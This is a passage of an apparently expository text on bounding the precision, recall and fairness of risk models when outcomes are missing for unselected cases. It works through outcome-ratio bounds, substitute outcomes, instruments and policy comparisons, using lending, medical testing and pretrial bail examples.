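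Each case had 50 covariates, of which 20 affected selection and 25 affected the outcome. The researchers used random forests for the first-stage models and a lasso regression, which drops unhelpful covariates, for the bounds. They repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each sample size.

| Cases | Upper bound on recall: average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Lower bound on recall: average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation |
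|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.545 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.504 | −0.003 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.544 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.504 | −0.004 | 0.010 |
| 2,500 | 0.544 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.504 | −0.003 | 0.007 |

These biases are small, and the paper describes them as quickly converging to zero. The table doesn't show this for the lower bound, whose bias is about the same at 2,500 cases as at 500. The true range is only about four percentage points wide, so a bias of 0.003 is nearly a tenth of its width. This bias is at least in the safe direction, because a lower bound that is too low makes the range slightly too wide.

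A separate simulation tested how accurately the method estimates the upper limit on the positive rate for each kind of case. With 5,000 cases and 500 covariates, its average squared error was 1.9% higher than that of an ideal version that knew the true selection probabilities and positive rates. A simpler method without sample splitting or the doubly robust correction had an error 18.4% higher than the ideal version's, but it was competitive with 1,000 cases.

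The researchers also checked confidence intervals for bounds on two linear measures, mean squared error and accuracy. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true bounds about 95% of the time, although the standard errors were slightly too small in small samples. The researchers did not report coverage for recall.

None of these simulations involved choosing the most extreme of many officers' limits, so they don't show how well the smoothed version works. Positive outcomes also made up about 44% of the simulated cases, whereas only 2% of funded loans defaulted within five months in the Australian bank data that Rambachan and colleagues analyse in the same paper.

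## Bounds from limits on unrecorded differences and from substitute outcomes

About a third of the applications in the Australian bank data became loans. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants could be anything from about 0.7% to 67%. The study of these data uses no instrument, so narrowing the range requires an assumption about the applicants who never got a loan. The analyst can assume a limit on how much they differ from borrowers with the same recorded data, or use a related outcome that the bank observes for everyone, such as default on a credit card.

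### One gap, several assumptions

Both options limit the confounding function δ(x), the gap between the positive rate among unselected cases and the rate m(x) among selected cases with the same covariates. Rambachan and colleagues build their framework on this gap because it is the only unknown in the positive rate among all cases. The analyst chooses the lowest and highest gap to allow for each kind of case. The earlier approaches each amount to a particular choice, shown here with the 142 refused applicants whom the model flagged in the loan example:

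| Assumption | Lowest gap | Highest gap | Default rate among refused flagged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| None (worst case) | −m(x) | 1 − m(x) | 0 to 1 |
| Valid instrument | (L(x) − m(x)) / P(D=0 given x) | (U(x) − m(x)) / P(D=0 given x) | 0.37 to 0.93 |

Any limits on the gap give new values of L(x) and U(x) to use in the usual precision and recall formulas. Coston, Kennedy and Rambachan called the approach a "mean outcome sensitivity model" in an early version of this work, *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding*.

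### Outcome-ratio bounds

Outcome-ratio bounds limit how many times likelier a positive outcome is among unselected cases than among selected cases with the same covariates:

Γ_low × m(x) ≤ P(Y\*=1 | D=0, X=x) ≤ Γ_high × m(x).

The gap then lies between (Γ_low − 1) × m(x) and (Γ_high − 1) × m(x). If Γ_high × m(x) is above 1, the analyst should use 1 as the upper limit.

Suppose refused applicants are at least as likely to default as similar approved ones, but at most twice as likely. Of the approved applicants with a flag, 26.4% defaulted, so between 37 and 75 of the 142 refused ones would have. Of the approved applicants without a flag, 5.9% defaulted, so between 5 and 11 of the 90 refused ones would have. Other ratios give these ranges:

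| Allowed ratio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.264 | 0.749 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.264 to 0.310 | 0.735 to 0.779 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.264 to 0.357 | 0.722 to 0.802 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.264 to 0.451 | 0.697 to 0.836 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.217 to 0.357 | 0.681 to 0.814 |

The ranges for recall are much narrower than the worst-case range of 0.362 to 0.875, and they stay narrow when positive cases are rare. In the earlier example with ten known defaulters, the worst-case range for recall was 0.07 to 0.98. Assuming a ratio between 1 and 2 narrows it to 0.73 to 0.81, because the number of hidden defaulters then shrinks along with the number of known ones. But the assumption also becomes more demanding. When 0.6% of approved applicants default, a ratio of 2 allows a default rate of only 1.2% among refused applicants.

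The method multiplies the ratio by m(x), which is undefined if the bank never approved a certain kind of applicant. If the bank approved some but none defaulted, m(x) is zero, and the method assumes that no refused applicants of that kind would have defaulted either.

### How to defend a ratio

The direction of an unrecorded difference is often easier to defend than its size. If officers refuse applicants who worry them, refused applicants are probably at least as risky as similar approved ones, so the lower limit can be 1. Doctors test the patients who worry them, so in their case the upper limit can be 1. In the breast cancer rates that Balachandar and colleagues used, untested women had about a third of the risk of tested women.

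Lenders have long made similar assumptions. Rambachan and colleagues note that credit researchers estimate the default rate of rejected applicants by coarsely adjusting the rate of accepted ones. They also note that Kleinberg and colleagues evaluated their bail model under several assumptions about how often detained defendants would have missed court.

The ratio has to compare people with the same recorded data. In the loan example, even if refused applicants were as risky as approved ones with the same flag, refused applicants as a whole would be 1.44 times as likely to default because more of them were flagged. An outside estimate that compares all refused applicants with all approved ones therefore overstates the ratio the analyst needs. The figure is also a useful benchmark, because the ratio would be 1.44 if the data lacked the flag. Allowing a ratio of 1.5 therefore covers unrecorded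 information about as important as the flag.

The ratio also depends on how good the decision makers are. Officer B's approved loans to flagged applicants had a default rate of 7%. If A's and B's caseloads were comparable, at least 57% of the flagged applicants B refused would have defaulted, which makes the ratio at least 7.6. A limit of 2 would be far too low for a bank full of officers like B, though it may seem generous to someone who thinks officers predict default only slightly better than the data alone would allow.

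### Substitute outcomes

Some institutions have an outcome that resembles the missing one and is available for everybody. A mortgage lender may know whether an applicant defaulted on a credit card, and a hospital may know an untested patient's later health. Write W for this substitute outcome. Rambachan and colleagues assume that W agrees with Y\* equally often among unselected and selected cases with the same covariates:

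P(Y\*=W | D=0, X=x) = P(Y\*=W | D=1, X=x).

Let a be this rate of agreement, which the analyst can measure among selected cases, and let b be the share of unselected cases for which W is 1. The positive rate among unselected cases then lies between |1 − a − b| and 1 − |a − b|.

For example, suppose that 40% of the flagged applicants who were refused defaulted on a credit card, and that card and loan outcomes agree for 90% of the approved ones. By assumption, they would also agree for 90% of the refused ones, so 10 of every 100 flagged applicants who were refused would have a different outcome on the loan. The number who would default on the loan is lowest, at 30, if all ten defaulted on the card but would repay the loan, and highest, at 50, if all ten paid their card bills but would default on the loan. Precision is therefore between 0.277 and 0.348.

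The limits are 2 × min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b) apart, so a substitute that is almost always 0 gives a narrow range even if it is uninformative. In the extreme case where W is 0 for everyone, it agrees with Y\* exactly when someone repays. Equal agreement then means equal repayment rates, which is unconfoundedness, so the range shrinks to a single number even though W contains no information.

Equal agreement can also fail when the substitute has the same error rates in both groups. Suppose that, among both approved and refused applicants, 60% of loan defaulters also default on a card, and 95% of loan repayers don't. At a loan default rate of 26.4%, the two outcomes agree for 86% of applicants. If the refused applicants' true default rate is 60%, the outcomes agree for only 74% of them, because they agree less often for defaulters than for repayers. The analyst would see card defaults among 38%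 of refused applicants and, assuming 86% agreement, calculate a range of 0.24 to 0.52, which excludes the true rate. If the analyst instead assumed that the 60% and 95% applied to both groups, the calculated rate would be (0.38 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.60, which is the true rate.

The substitute outcome can also be missing or biased. An applicant whom every lender turns down may have no credit card, so no default on one can be observed. Medical spending is a common substitute for health, but De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) recount in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that Black patients in the United States often incur considerably lower costs than white patients with similar needs. An analyst who leaves race out of X would therefore mix groups in which spending and health agree to different degrees.

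### Limiting the effect on the decision

Most sensitivity models in causal inference limit how strongly unrecorded factors affected the decision. The best known are the marginal sensitivity model, Rosenbaum's model and partial c-dependence. They can all be stated in terms of the true outcome, since whatever officers knew matters here only if it made them treat would-be defaulters and would-be repayers differently. For the refused applicants with a flag, the models give:

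| Model | What the analyst limits | Limit | Default rate among refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome ratio | Default rate of refused relative to approved applicants | 0.5 to 2 | 0.13 to 0.53 | 0.217 to 0.357 |
| Marginal sensitivity | Odds of approval given the true outcome, relative to the odds for all similar applicants | 0.5 to 2 | 0.13 to 0.53 | 0.217 to 0.357 |
| Rosenbaum | Odds of approval for would-be defaulters relative to would-be repayers | 0.5 to 2 | 0.15 to 0.42 | 0.224 to 0.318 |
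| Partial c-dependence | Change in the chance of approval from knowing the true outcome | 10 percentage points | 0.16 to 0.40 | 0.228 to 0.312 |

The same "factor of 2" means different things in different models, so analysts can't carry a plausible value over from one to another.

Rambachan and colleagues prove that the marginal sensitivity model and Rosenbaum's model each imply outcome-ratio bounds with the same factor. The proof uses Bayes' rule to show that the odds of approval for would-be defaulters, divided by the odds for all similar applicants, equal the default rate among approved applicants divided by the rate among refused ones. The converse holds only in part, because the marginal sensitivity model also limits the ratio of repayment rates, which can matter when defaults are common. If half of approved applicants default, an outcome-ratio bound of 2 allows every refused applicant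 to default, but the marginal sensitivity model with the same factor allows at most 75%. Rosenbaum's model is tighter than both, because for a yes-or-no outcome it limits the ratio of the odds of default. Replacing it with outcome-ratio bounds gives a correct range that is wider than necessary.

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to place limits on outcomes directly because it is hard to reason about how unrecorded factors influenced judges, doctors or managers, and because the final decision often combines several people's choices. That seems right for lending, where both the bank and the applicant decide. But if an analyst can interview the loan officers, a limit on the decision may be easier to justify.

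Another approach is to assume an exact difference and then vary it. The analyst might multiply the odds of default by 2 for all refused applicants, calculate recall, and repeat with other multipliers. In the loan example, multipliers from 0.5 to 2 give a recall of 0.732 to 0.761. If the multiplier can differ between flagged and unflagged applicants, the range is 0.691 to 0.795. Using one multiplier for everyone excludes the possibility that officers spotted hidden risk well in one group and poorly in the other.

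### Agreement among experts

Neither an instrument nor a ratio helps with applicants whom every officer refuses. To find such cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues fit a model of past decisions and pick those with a very low chance of selection, such as below 5%. They then fill in the outcome that the experts seem to expect. In lending, this sets the default rate among those applicants to 1, which is one end of the worst-case range.

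They tried this on data from the Allegheny County child abuse hotline, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was removal of the child from home within two years, which they could observe only if a worker opened an investigation, so D=1 means "screened in" here. They filled in a negative outcome for calls that workers would almost certainly screen out. Doing so did not change overall performance on the real data, probably because there were few such calls. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently screened out many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls did poorly on this data, but this was visible only when the evaluation included the filled-in cases. Because the altered data made the workers' confident decisions correct, the experiment shows what the method can achieve when experts are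 right, not whether they are.

Confident predictions of a decision don't always mean that experts agree. If one worker takes all the night calls, a model may predict that worker's habits very well. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more. They treat a prediction as evidence of agreement only if it doesn't depend mainly on one expert or a small group. On hotline data, learning from such agreement improved precision for high-risk cases that the recorded outcome did not fully capture.

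Even when experts genuinely agree, their reasons may be unrelated to risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of defendants who are ineligible for bail, whom all judges would detain. But if the law requires detention, the judges' agreement is weak evidence of whether any of those defendants would have missed court. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that observed data alone cannot validate the assumption that experts who agree are right. A more cautious analyst could use agreement only to bound the default rate, for instance by assuming that at least half of the applicants whom every officer refuses would default.

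### Personal loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied outcome-ratio bounds to 372,346 personal loan applications submitted to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The loans were for up to A$50,000, with a median of A$10,000. An application counted as funded if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted the terms. About a third were funded, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers fixed the lower ratio at 1 and varied the upper one.

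They first compared two risk scores for individual applicants. The benchmark score, m(x), predicts default among funded loans. The cautious score is the upper limit on each applicant's default risk at a ratio of 2, which equals m(x) × (1 + P(D=0 | X=x)). It nearly doubles the estimated risk of applicants who rarely get a loan but hardly changes it for those who nearly always do. If the bank funded only the least risky third, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

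They then evaluated a benchmark score with two measures. The first was the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of truly negative cases that the model flags) as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The area was 0.637 under unconfoundedness and between 0.575 and 0.705 at a ratio of up to 1.5. The score is therefore better than guessing throughout that range, but it could be weak or fairly good.

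The second measure was mean squared error, the average of (s(X) − Y\*)². The reported figures were 0.143 under unconfoundedness and between 0.138 and 0.182 at a ratio of up to 2. These figures look too large for a rare outcome. If 2% of borrowers default, predicting 2% for everyone gives a mean squared error of about 0.02, whose square root is 0.14. The reported figures may therefore be square roots of the mean squared error, although the paper does not label them that way.

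Under unconfoundedness, the error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median income and 0.136 for the others. As the allowed ratio grows, the two groups' ranges widen and first overlap at a ratio of 1.69. This is the breakdown value, the smallest amount of confounding at which a conclusion could fail. It would be the same for the square roots of the errors, because taking roots doesn't change which error is larger.

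Rambachan and colleagues write that to rule out the disparity, one would have to argue that unfunded applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. However, a ratio of 1.69 for everyone would not close the gap. The error ranges for the two income groups meet at 1.69 only because the ratio can differ between the groups. Where they meet, the higher-income group's error is at its highest and the lower-income group's is at its lowest, which roughly means that hidden risk is concentrated among unfunded applicants with higher incomes.

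The lower limit of 1 also affects the breakdown value. Rambachan and colleagues mention that applicants may turn down a loan because another bank made them an offer, and these applicants could well be safer than those who accept. Allowing ratios below 1 would widen both groups' ranges, so the breakdown value could fall but not rise.

When defaults are rare, squared error is higher in a group with more defaults, even if the score is equally informative about both groups. The difference in squared error therefore doesn't show that the score ranks lower-income applicants less well. Under unconfoundedness, the area under the curve was 0.616 for them and 0.603 for the others, and the two ranges already overlapped at a ratio of 1.25.

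The analysis does not show whether the true ratio is nearer 1 or 3. The researchers could have checked if they had had an instrument, such as random assignment of applications to officers.

### Combining these limits with an instrument

All these assumptions limit the same gap, so an analyst who accepts several of them can combine their limits as with different officers' limits, by keeping only the values of the gap that satisfy them all. In the loan example, suppose also that 10% of the refused applicants without a flag defaulted on a card, and that card and loan outcomes agreed for 95% of the approved applicants without a flag.

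| Assumptions | Would-be defaulters among the 142 refused with a flag | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable officers | 52 to 132 | 0.300 to 0.500 | 0.556 to 0.847 |
| Ratio of 1 to 2 | 37 to 75 | 0.264 to 0.357 | 0.722 to 0.802 |
| Card defaults, equal agreement | 43 to 71 | 0.277 to 0.348 | 0.718 to 0.801 |
| Comparable officers and ratio | 52 to 75 | 0.300 to 0.357 | 0.747 to 0.799 |
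| All three | 52 to 71 | 0.300 to 0.348 | 0.747 to 0.794 |

The instrument raises the lower limit on precision, and the other assumptions bring down the upper one.

Now suppose the analyst had allowed a ratio of at most 1.25. Under that assumption, at most 47 of the refused applicants with a flag would have defaulted, but the officers' records imply at least 52. No gap satisfies both assumptions, so at least one of them must be false, unless the conflict is due to sampling error.

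An analyst can't tell from the records which assumption is wrong. If the officers' caseloads were comparable, the ratio for flagged applicants was at least 1.39. If the ratio was at most 1.25, officer A's flagged applicants defaulted at a rate at least 1.3 percentage points above the rate for all flagged applicants. An analyst who knows that the bank assigned applications by lottery and offered everyone the same terms should drop the 1.25 limit. If the bank assigned applications informally, a difference of 1.3 points would be unsurprising.

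An almost empty intersection is also suspect. With a ratio of at most 1.4, precision would be between 0.300 and 0.301. This range is narrow only because the two assumptions are barely compatible, and a slight error in either could put the true value outside it. Trimming estimated limits that cross can also hide a contradiction, so an analyst who combines assumptions should first count the cases with crossed limits and measure how far they cross.

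## Comparing models, decision makers and groups

A lender may be able to tell which of two models has the higher recall even when their ranges for recall overlap almost completely. Each range allows for every possible set of missing outcomes, but the refused applicants have only one true set, which is the same for both models. Which model has the higher recall therefore depends only on the applicants they classify differently.

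### Two models and the same applicants

Let F₁ and F₂ be the two models' flags. Both recalls have the same denominator, the share of all applicants who would default, so

recall₁ − recall₂ = [P(F₁=1, Y\*=1) − P(F₂=1, Y\*=1)] / P(Y\*=1).

Defaulters whom both models flag appear in both terms of the numerator and cancel, which leaves

recall₁ − recall₂ = [P(F₁=1, F₂=0, Y\*=1) − P(F₁=0, F₂=1, Y\*=1)] / P(Y\*=1).

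The first model has higher recall than the second if the would-be defaulters that only the first flags outnumber those that only the second flags. Hidden defaulters whom both models flag, or neither does, enlarge recall's denominator, which can shrink the difference in recall but can't change its sign.

Suppose the bank in the loan example is considering a new model that also flags 400 of the 1,000 applicants.

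| Flagged by | Approved and defaulted | Approved and repaid | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 65 | 138 | 137 |
| Old model only | 3 | 52 | 5 |
| New model only | 14 | 36 | 10 |
| Neither | 16 | 444 | 80 |

Without further assumptions, recall is between 0.362 and 0.875 for the old model and between 0.432 and 0.922 for the new one. Subtracting these ranges suggests that the new model's recall could be anything from 44 percentage points lower to 56 points higher.

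But at least 14 of the applicants whom only the new model flags would default, and at most 8 of those whom only the old model flags would. The new model therefore flags at least six more defaulters, whatever the refused applicants would have done. The difference in recall is smallest, at 6/320 or 0.019, if the new model flags six more defaulters out of a total of 320. It is largest, at 21/108 or 0.194, if the new model flags 21 more out of a total of 108.

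Because both models flag 400 applicants, the shared defaulters also cancel from the difference in precision, which is between 6/400 and 21/400, or 0.015 and 0.053. If the models flagged different numbers, the shared defaulters would not cancel completely, because each model's precision would divide them by a different number.

The sign is not always this clear. If officers had refused 12 of the applicants whom only the old model flags, instead of 5, as many as 15 of that group could be defaulters, and the old model could be ahead by one. The analyst would then need an instrument or a limit on the outcome ratio to settle the sign, but would only have to tighten the bounds on the default rates in the two groups where the models disagree.

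### A model and the people it might replace

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, apply the same idea to comparing a proposed decision rule with the people who currently decide. Suppose doctors choose which patients to test, and a hospital wants to know whether a rule would choose better. The doctors' recall is the share of ill patients they test. Let T be 1 if the rule would test a patient, and let D be 1 if a doctor did. Then

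rule's recall − doctors' recall = [P(T=1, D=0, Y\*=1) − P(T=0, D=1, Y\*=1)] / P(Y\*=1).

The hospital knows the second term in the numerator, because the doctors tested those patients. The sign therefore depends on a single unknown, the number of ill patients whom only the rule would test. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

| Who would test the patient | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|
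| Doctors and rule | 200 | 80 |
| Doctors only | 100 | 10 |
| Rule only | 100 | unknown |
| Neither | 600 | unknown |

The rule has higher recall if more than 10 of the 100 patients in the third row are ill. With no assumptions, the difference in recall lies between −0.111 and 0.474. Subtracting separate ranges for the two recalls would give a wider range, −0.884 to 0.833, mostly because of the 600 patients whom nobody would test. Suppose the hospital assigned patients to doctors at random, and the results of a doctor who tests more freely imply that at least 15% of the patients in the third row are ill. That would show that the rule has higher recall, even if the hospital knew nothing about the 600.

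Guerdan and colleagues prove that comparing the policies directly narrows the range for their difference in accuracy (the share of correct decisions) by at least twice the uncertainty about patients whom neither would test. In this example, the range shrinks from 140 percentage points to 20.

They also prove that the direct comparison doesn't help with precision, because the doctors' precision is known exactly, at 90/300, and there is no shared uncertainty to cancel. This result doesn't apply to two models that both flag people with missing outcomes. In the loan example, subtracting separate ranges for precision gives −0.328 to 0.395, while the direct comparison gives 0.015 to 0.053.

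The method requires a known rule that uses only recorded data, and every patient must have some chance of being tested and some chance of not being tested. The analyst supplies limits on the positive rate among unselected cases. These limits can come from an instrument or from a model of confounding, such as the marginal sensitivity model.

Guerdan and colleagues also describe an option for institutions that don't assign cases at random. It keeps the exclusion restriction but replaces random assignment with the assumption that some weighted mix of the officers' approved loans has the same unrecorded traits as the refused applications. The default rate among refused applicants must then lie between the lowest and highest rates on the officers' approved loans. For flagged applicants in the loan example, the range would be 0.07 to 0.40. The assumption is strong because it rules out refused applicants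 being riskier on average than every officer's borrowers.

### How the direct comparison performed

In simulations with either an instrument or a correct limit on confounding, the direct comparison gave narrower ranges than separate bounds for every measure except precision. A weaker instrument made the ranges wider but not wrong. They became wrong when the instrument affected outcomes directly. In small samples, the separate bounds contained the true difference more often, because their extra width made up for estimation errors.

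The researchers also varied how much confounding the marginal sensitivity model allowed. In one simulation, comparing the policies directly could establish which had higher recall with confounding up to a factor of 2.3, while bounding each policy separately could do so only up to a factor of 1.4.

The researchers then used a synthetic version of records for about 48,000 patients whom a health system had considered for a care programme. They compared past enrolment decisions, which staff made with the help of an algorithm, with a rule that used predicted costs alone. Only about 1% of patients had enrolled, too few for informative bounds, so the researchers kept 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 others at random. Because the data did not identify physicians, they had no instrument, and they assumed a confounding factor of at most 1.2.

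The measure was negative predictive value, the share of people a policy leaves out who are truly negative. The direct comparison found the rule worse in every group except white patients under 65, while the separate bounds could establish this only for patients aged 65 and over. This shows how much the method can gain on realistic data, but it is weak evidence about the programme itself, because enrolled patients made up a far larger share of the sample than of the health system, and a limit of 1.2 allows for only a small effect of what physicians noticed. The researchers say the findings are not a conclusive assessment.

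### Do judges release the right people?

A judge can assess risk correctly and still release many defendants who then miss court. The judge may think detention does more harm to young people, or may have learned something in the courtroom that is not in the data. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for mistakes that neither preferences nor private information can explain.

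The analyst first decides which recorded characteristics may affect the judge's preferences, such as race and age. Among defendants who share those characteristics, a judge with accurate beliefs releases anyone whose risk is below some threshold and detains anyone whose risk is above it. Private information can change which defendants fall on each side, but every group of released defendants must still have an average risk at or below the threshold, and every group of detained ones an average at or above it. So, for defendants with the same race and age,

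highest rate of missed hearings in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit on that rate in any detained group.

For example, suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with clean records, releases 80 and detains 20. Eight of the 80 miss court. A more lenient colleague releases 95 of 100 comparable defendants, and 10 of them miss court. Even if the five detained would all have missed court too, the total would be 15 in 100, so at most 7 of the 20 people the first judge detained would have missed court, or 35%. The first judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age who have often missed hearings, and 40% of them miss court again. No single risk threshold for detention fits both decisions, because it would have to be at least 40% to release the second group and at most 35% to detain the first.

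Rambachan proves that the test cannot detect prediction mistakes without limits on the missing outcomes, because the judge might have known that everyone detained would miss court. Random assignment supplies these limits. The test also cannot detect mistakes if every recorded characteristic can affect the judge's preferences and the detained could be at least as risky as similar people the judge released.

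*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, at least 5,000 each. The researchers sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, using models trained on defendants whom other judges had released. For the instrument, they grouped judges into fifths by leniency and compared them within the same courtroom, shift and period.

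Between 48% and 56% of the judges failed the test at the 5% level, depending on which characteristics could affect preferences. After a correction for testing many judges, 20% to 32% failed. The headline estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes therefore refers to five of the 25 busiest judges. Other judges may have passed only because the bounds were too wide to reveal a mistake. When the outcome also included arrest for a new crime, at least 64% failed.

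The largest violations all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk. Where the estimates were informative, the judges reacted too little to the difference between these defendants. A failed test could also mean that the analyst misunderstood the judge's preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances missing from the data. If these made a defendant more likely to miss court but also made the judge more reluctant to detain, the judge could fail the test without having misjudged the risk.

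Rambachan also estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who failed. Replacing only their decisions about the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants never did worse than the judges and raised worst-case social welfare by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions lowered worst-case welfare by up to 25% under some ways of weighing missed hearings against unnecessary detention.

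Rambachan and Ludwig calculate the worst case separately for the rule and for the judge. The two worst cases may assume different values for the missing outcomes, so a better worst case doesn't prove that the rule would do better whatever those outcomes are. A direct comparison like that of Guerdan and colleagues could be more informative.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its advice.

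### One model and two groups

Comparing one model's recall in two groups differs from comparing two models because the groups contain different people. If the missing outcomes in one group don't restrict those in the other, subtracting the separate bounds gives the sharp range for the difference, as it did for the default rates of flagged and unflagged applicants.

Suppose the applicants in the loan example divide by age as follows, and we return to the old model:

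| Applicants | Approved and defaulted | Approved and repaid | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, flagged | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| Younger, unflagged | 10 | 200 | 40 |
| Older, flagged | 28 | 100 | 62 |
| Older, unflagged | 20 | 280 | 50 |

Recall is between 0.444 and 0.923 for younger applicants and between 0.286 and 0.818 for older ones. The difference (younger minus older) could therefore be anything from −0.374 to 0.637, including both endpoints.

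If an assumption limits each group separately, the two ranges narrow and the analyst can still subtract them. Suppose refused applicants are one to two times as likely to default as approved applicants with the same age group and flag, and the ratio can differ between the four rows. Recall is then 12 to 27 percentage points higher for younger applicants.

A shared restriction links the groups, so subtracting one group's separate bounds from the other's no longer gives the sharp range for the difference. If all four rows have the same unknown ratio, the difference in recall is between 19 and 20 points. A higher ratio raises recall by similar amounts in both groups, so it hardly changes the difference. The Australian bank's income-group result, by contrast, relied on letting the ratio differ between groups.

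The shared ratio makes the result look very precise, but the ratio could well be higher for older applicants if officers know more about them, perhaps because they have banked there for years. An analyst who is unsure could let the two ratios differ by a limited amount, which would give a range between the two just calculated.

### Is there a model that is better for both groups?

Guerdan and colleagues compare one proposed policy with the current one, while Liu and colleagues have since considered every possible alternative. The current model is on Liu and colleagues' fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative beats it when judged on both each group's errors and the gap between the two groups' flagging rates.

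One set of missing outcomes is enough to test whether any alternative makes fewer errors than the current model. It is the set in which the current model is right about every refused applicant. When two models agree about a refused applicant, they are both right or both wrong, so that applicant doesn't affect the difference in their errors. When they disagree, exactly one is right, so the alternative compares worst if the current model is right every time. If the alternative still makes fewer errors in that case, it makes fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are.

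The new model from the start of the loan comparison passes this check. Suppose that, in each age group, it removes the flag from 30 applicants and adds it to 30 others.

| Effect of switching to the new model | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Known repayers it stops flagging | 27 | 25 |
| Known defaulters it stops flagging | 1 | 2 |
| Known defaulters it starts flagging | 8 | 6 |
| Known repayers it starts flagging | 17 | 19 |
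| Reduction in known errors | 17 | 10 |
| Refused applicants whose flag changes | 7 | 8 |
| Smallest possible reduction in errors | 10 | 2 |

Among younger applicants, for example, the reduction in known errors is 27 − 1 + 8 − 17, or 17. Even if the new model is wrong about all seven refused younger applicants whose flag changes, it makes 10 fewer errors. It flags as many people in each group as the old model does, so the gap between the groups stays the same. The old model is therefore not on the frontier, even though its error rate is unknown.

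Liu and colleagues go further by finding the alternative with the largest gain guaranteed for both groups, among all models at least as fair as the current one. This alternative uses only the recorded covariates, not group membership. When no such gain exists, the current model is on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes, though not necessarily for the true set.

The result holds regardless of why decision makers selected the people they did, but it requires both positive and negative recorded outcomes for every kind of case. It therefore doesn't cover applicants whom every officer refuses. A fairness measure based on the number of people flagged can be calculated from the records, but one based on a gap in recall depends on the missing outcomes.

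Liu and colleagues show that fairness and accuracy generally conflict unless every model that can't be made more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for the other is also perfectly fair. There are exceptions when the set of achievable error rates has kinks. When fairness and accuracy conflict, a policymaker who cares about fairness may reasonably choose a model that is less accurate for both groups.

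Under US employment law, which Liu and colleagues cite, even a job-related selection procedure can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Because of selective labels, a regulator could be wrong about whether such an alternative exists.

Liu and colleagues so far have a statistical test for alternatives only under unconfoundedness and overlap. The usual test statistic works poorly here because, when the current model is on the frontier, the errors in its estimated performance and in the estimated frontier cancel, leaving no random variation to calibrate the test against. They avoid this by giving each case a weight of 0.5 in one estimate, chosen at random, and 1.5 in the other. They are still developing a procedure for sampling error when the missing outcomes are unrestricted, so a regulator with a small sample could not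 yet attach a confidence level to a finding like the one in the loan example.
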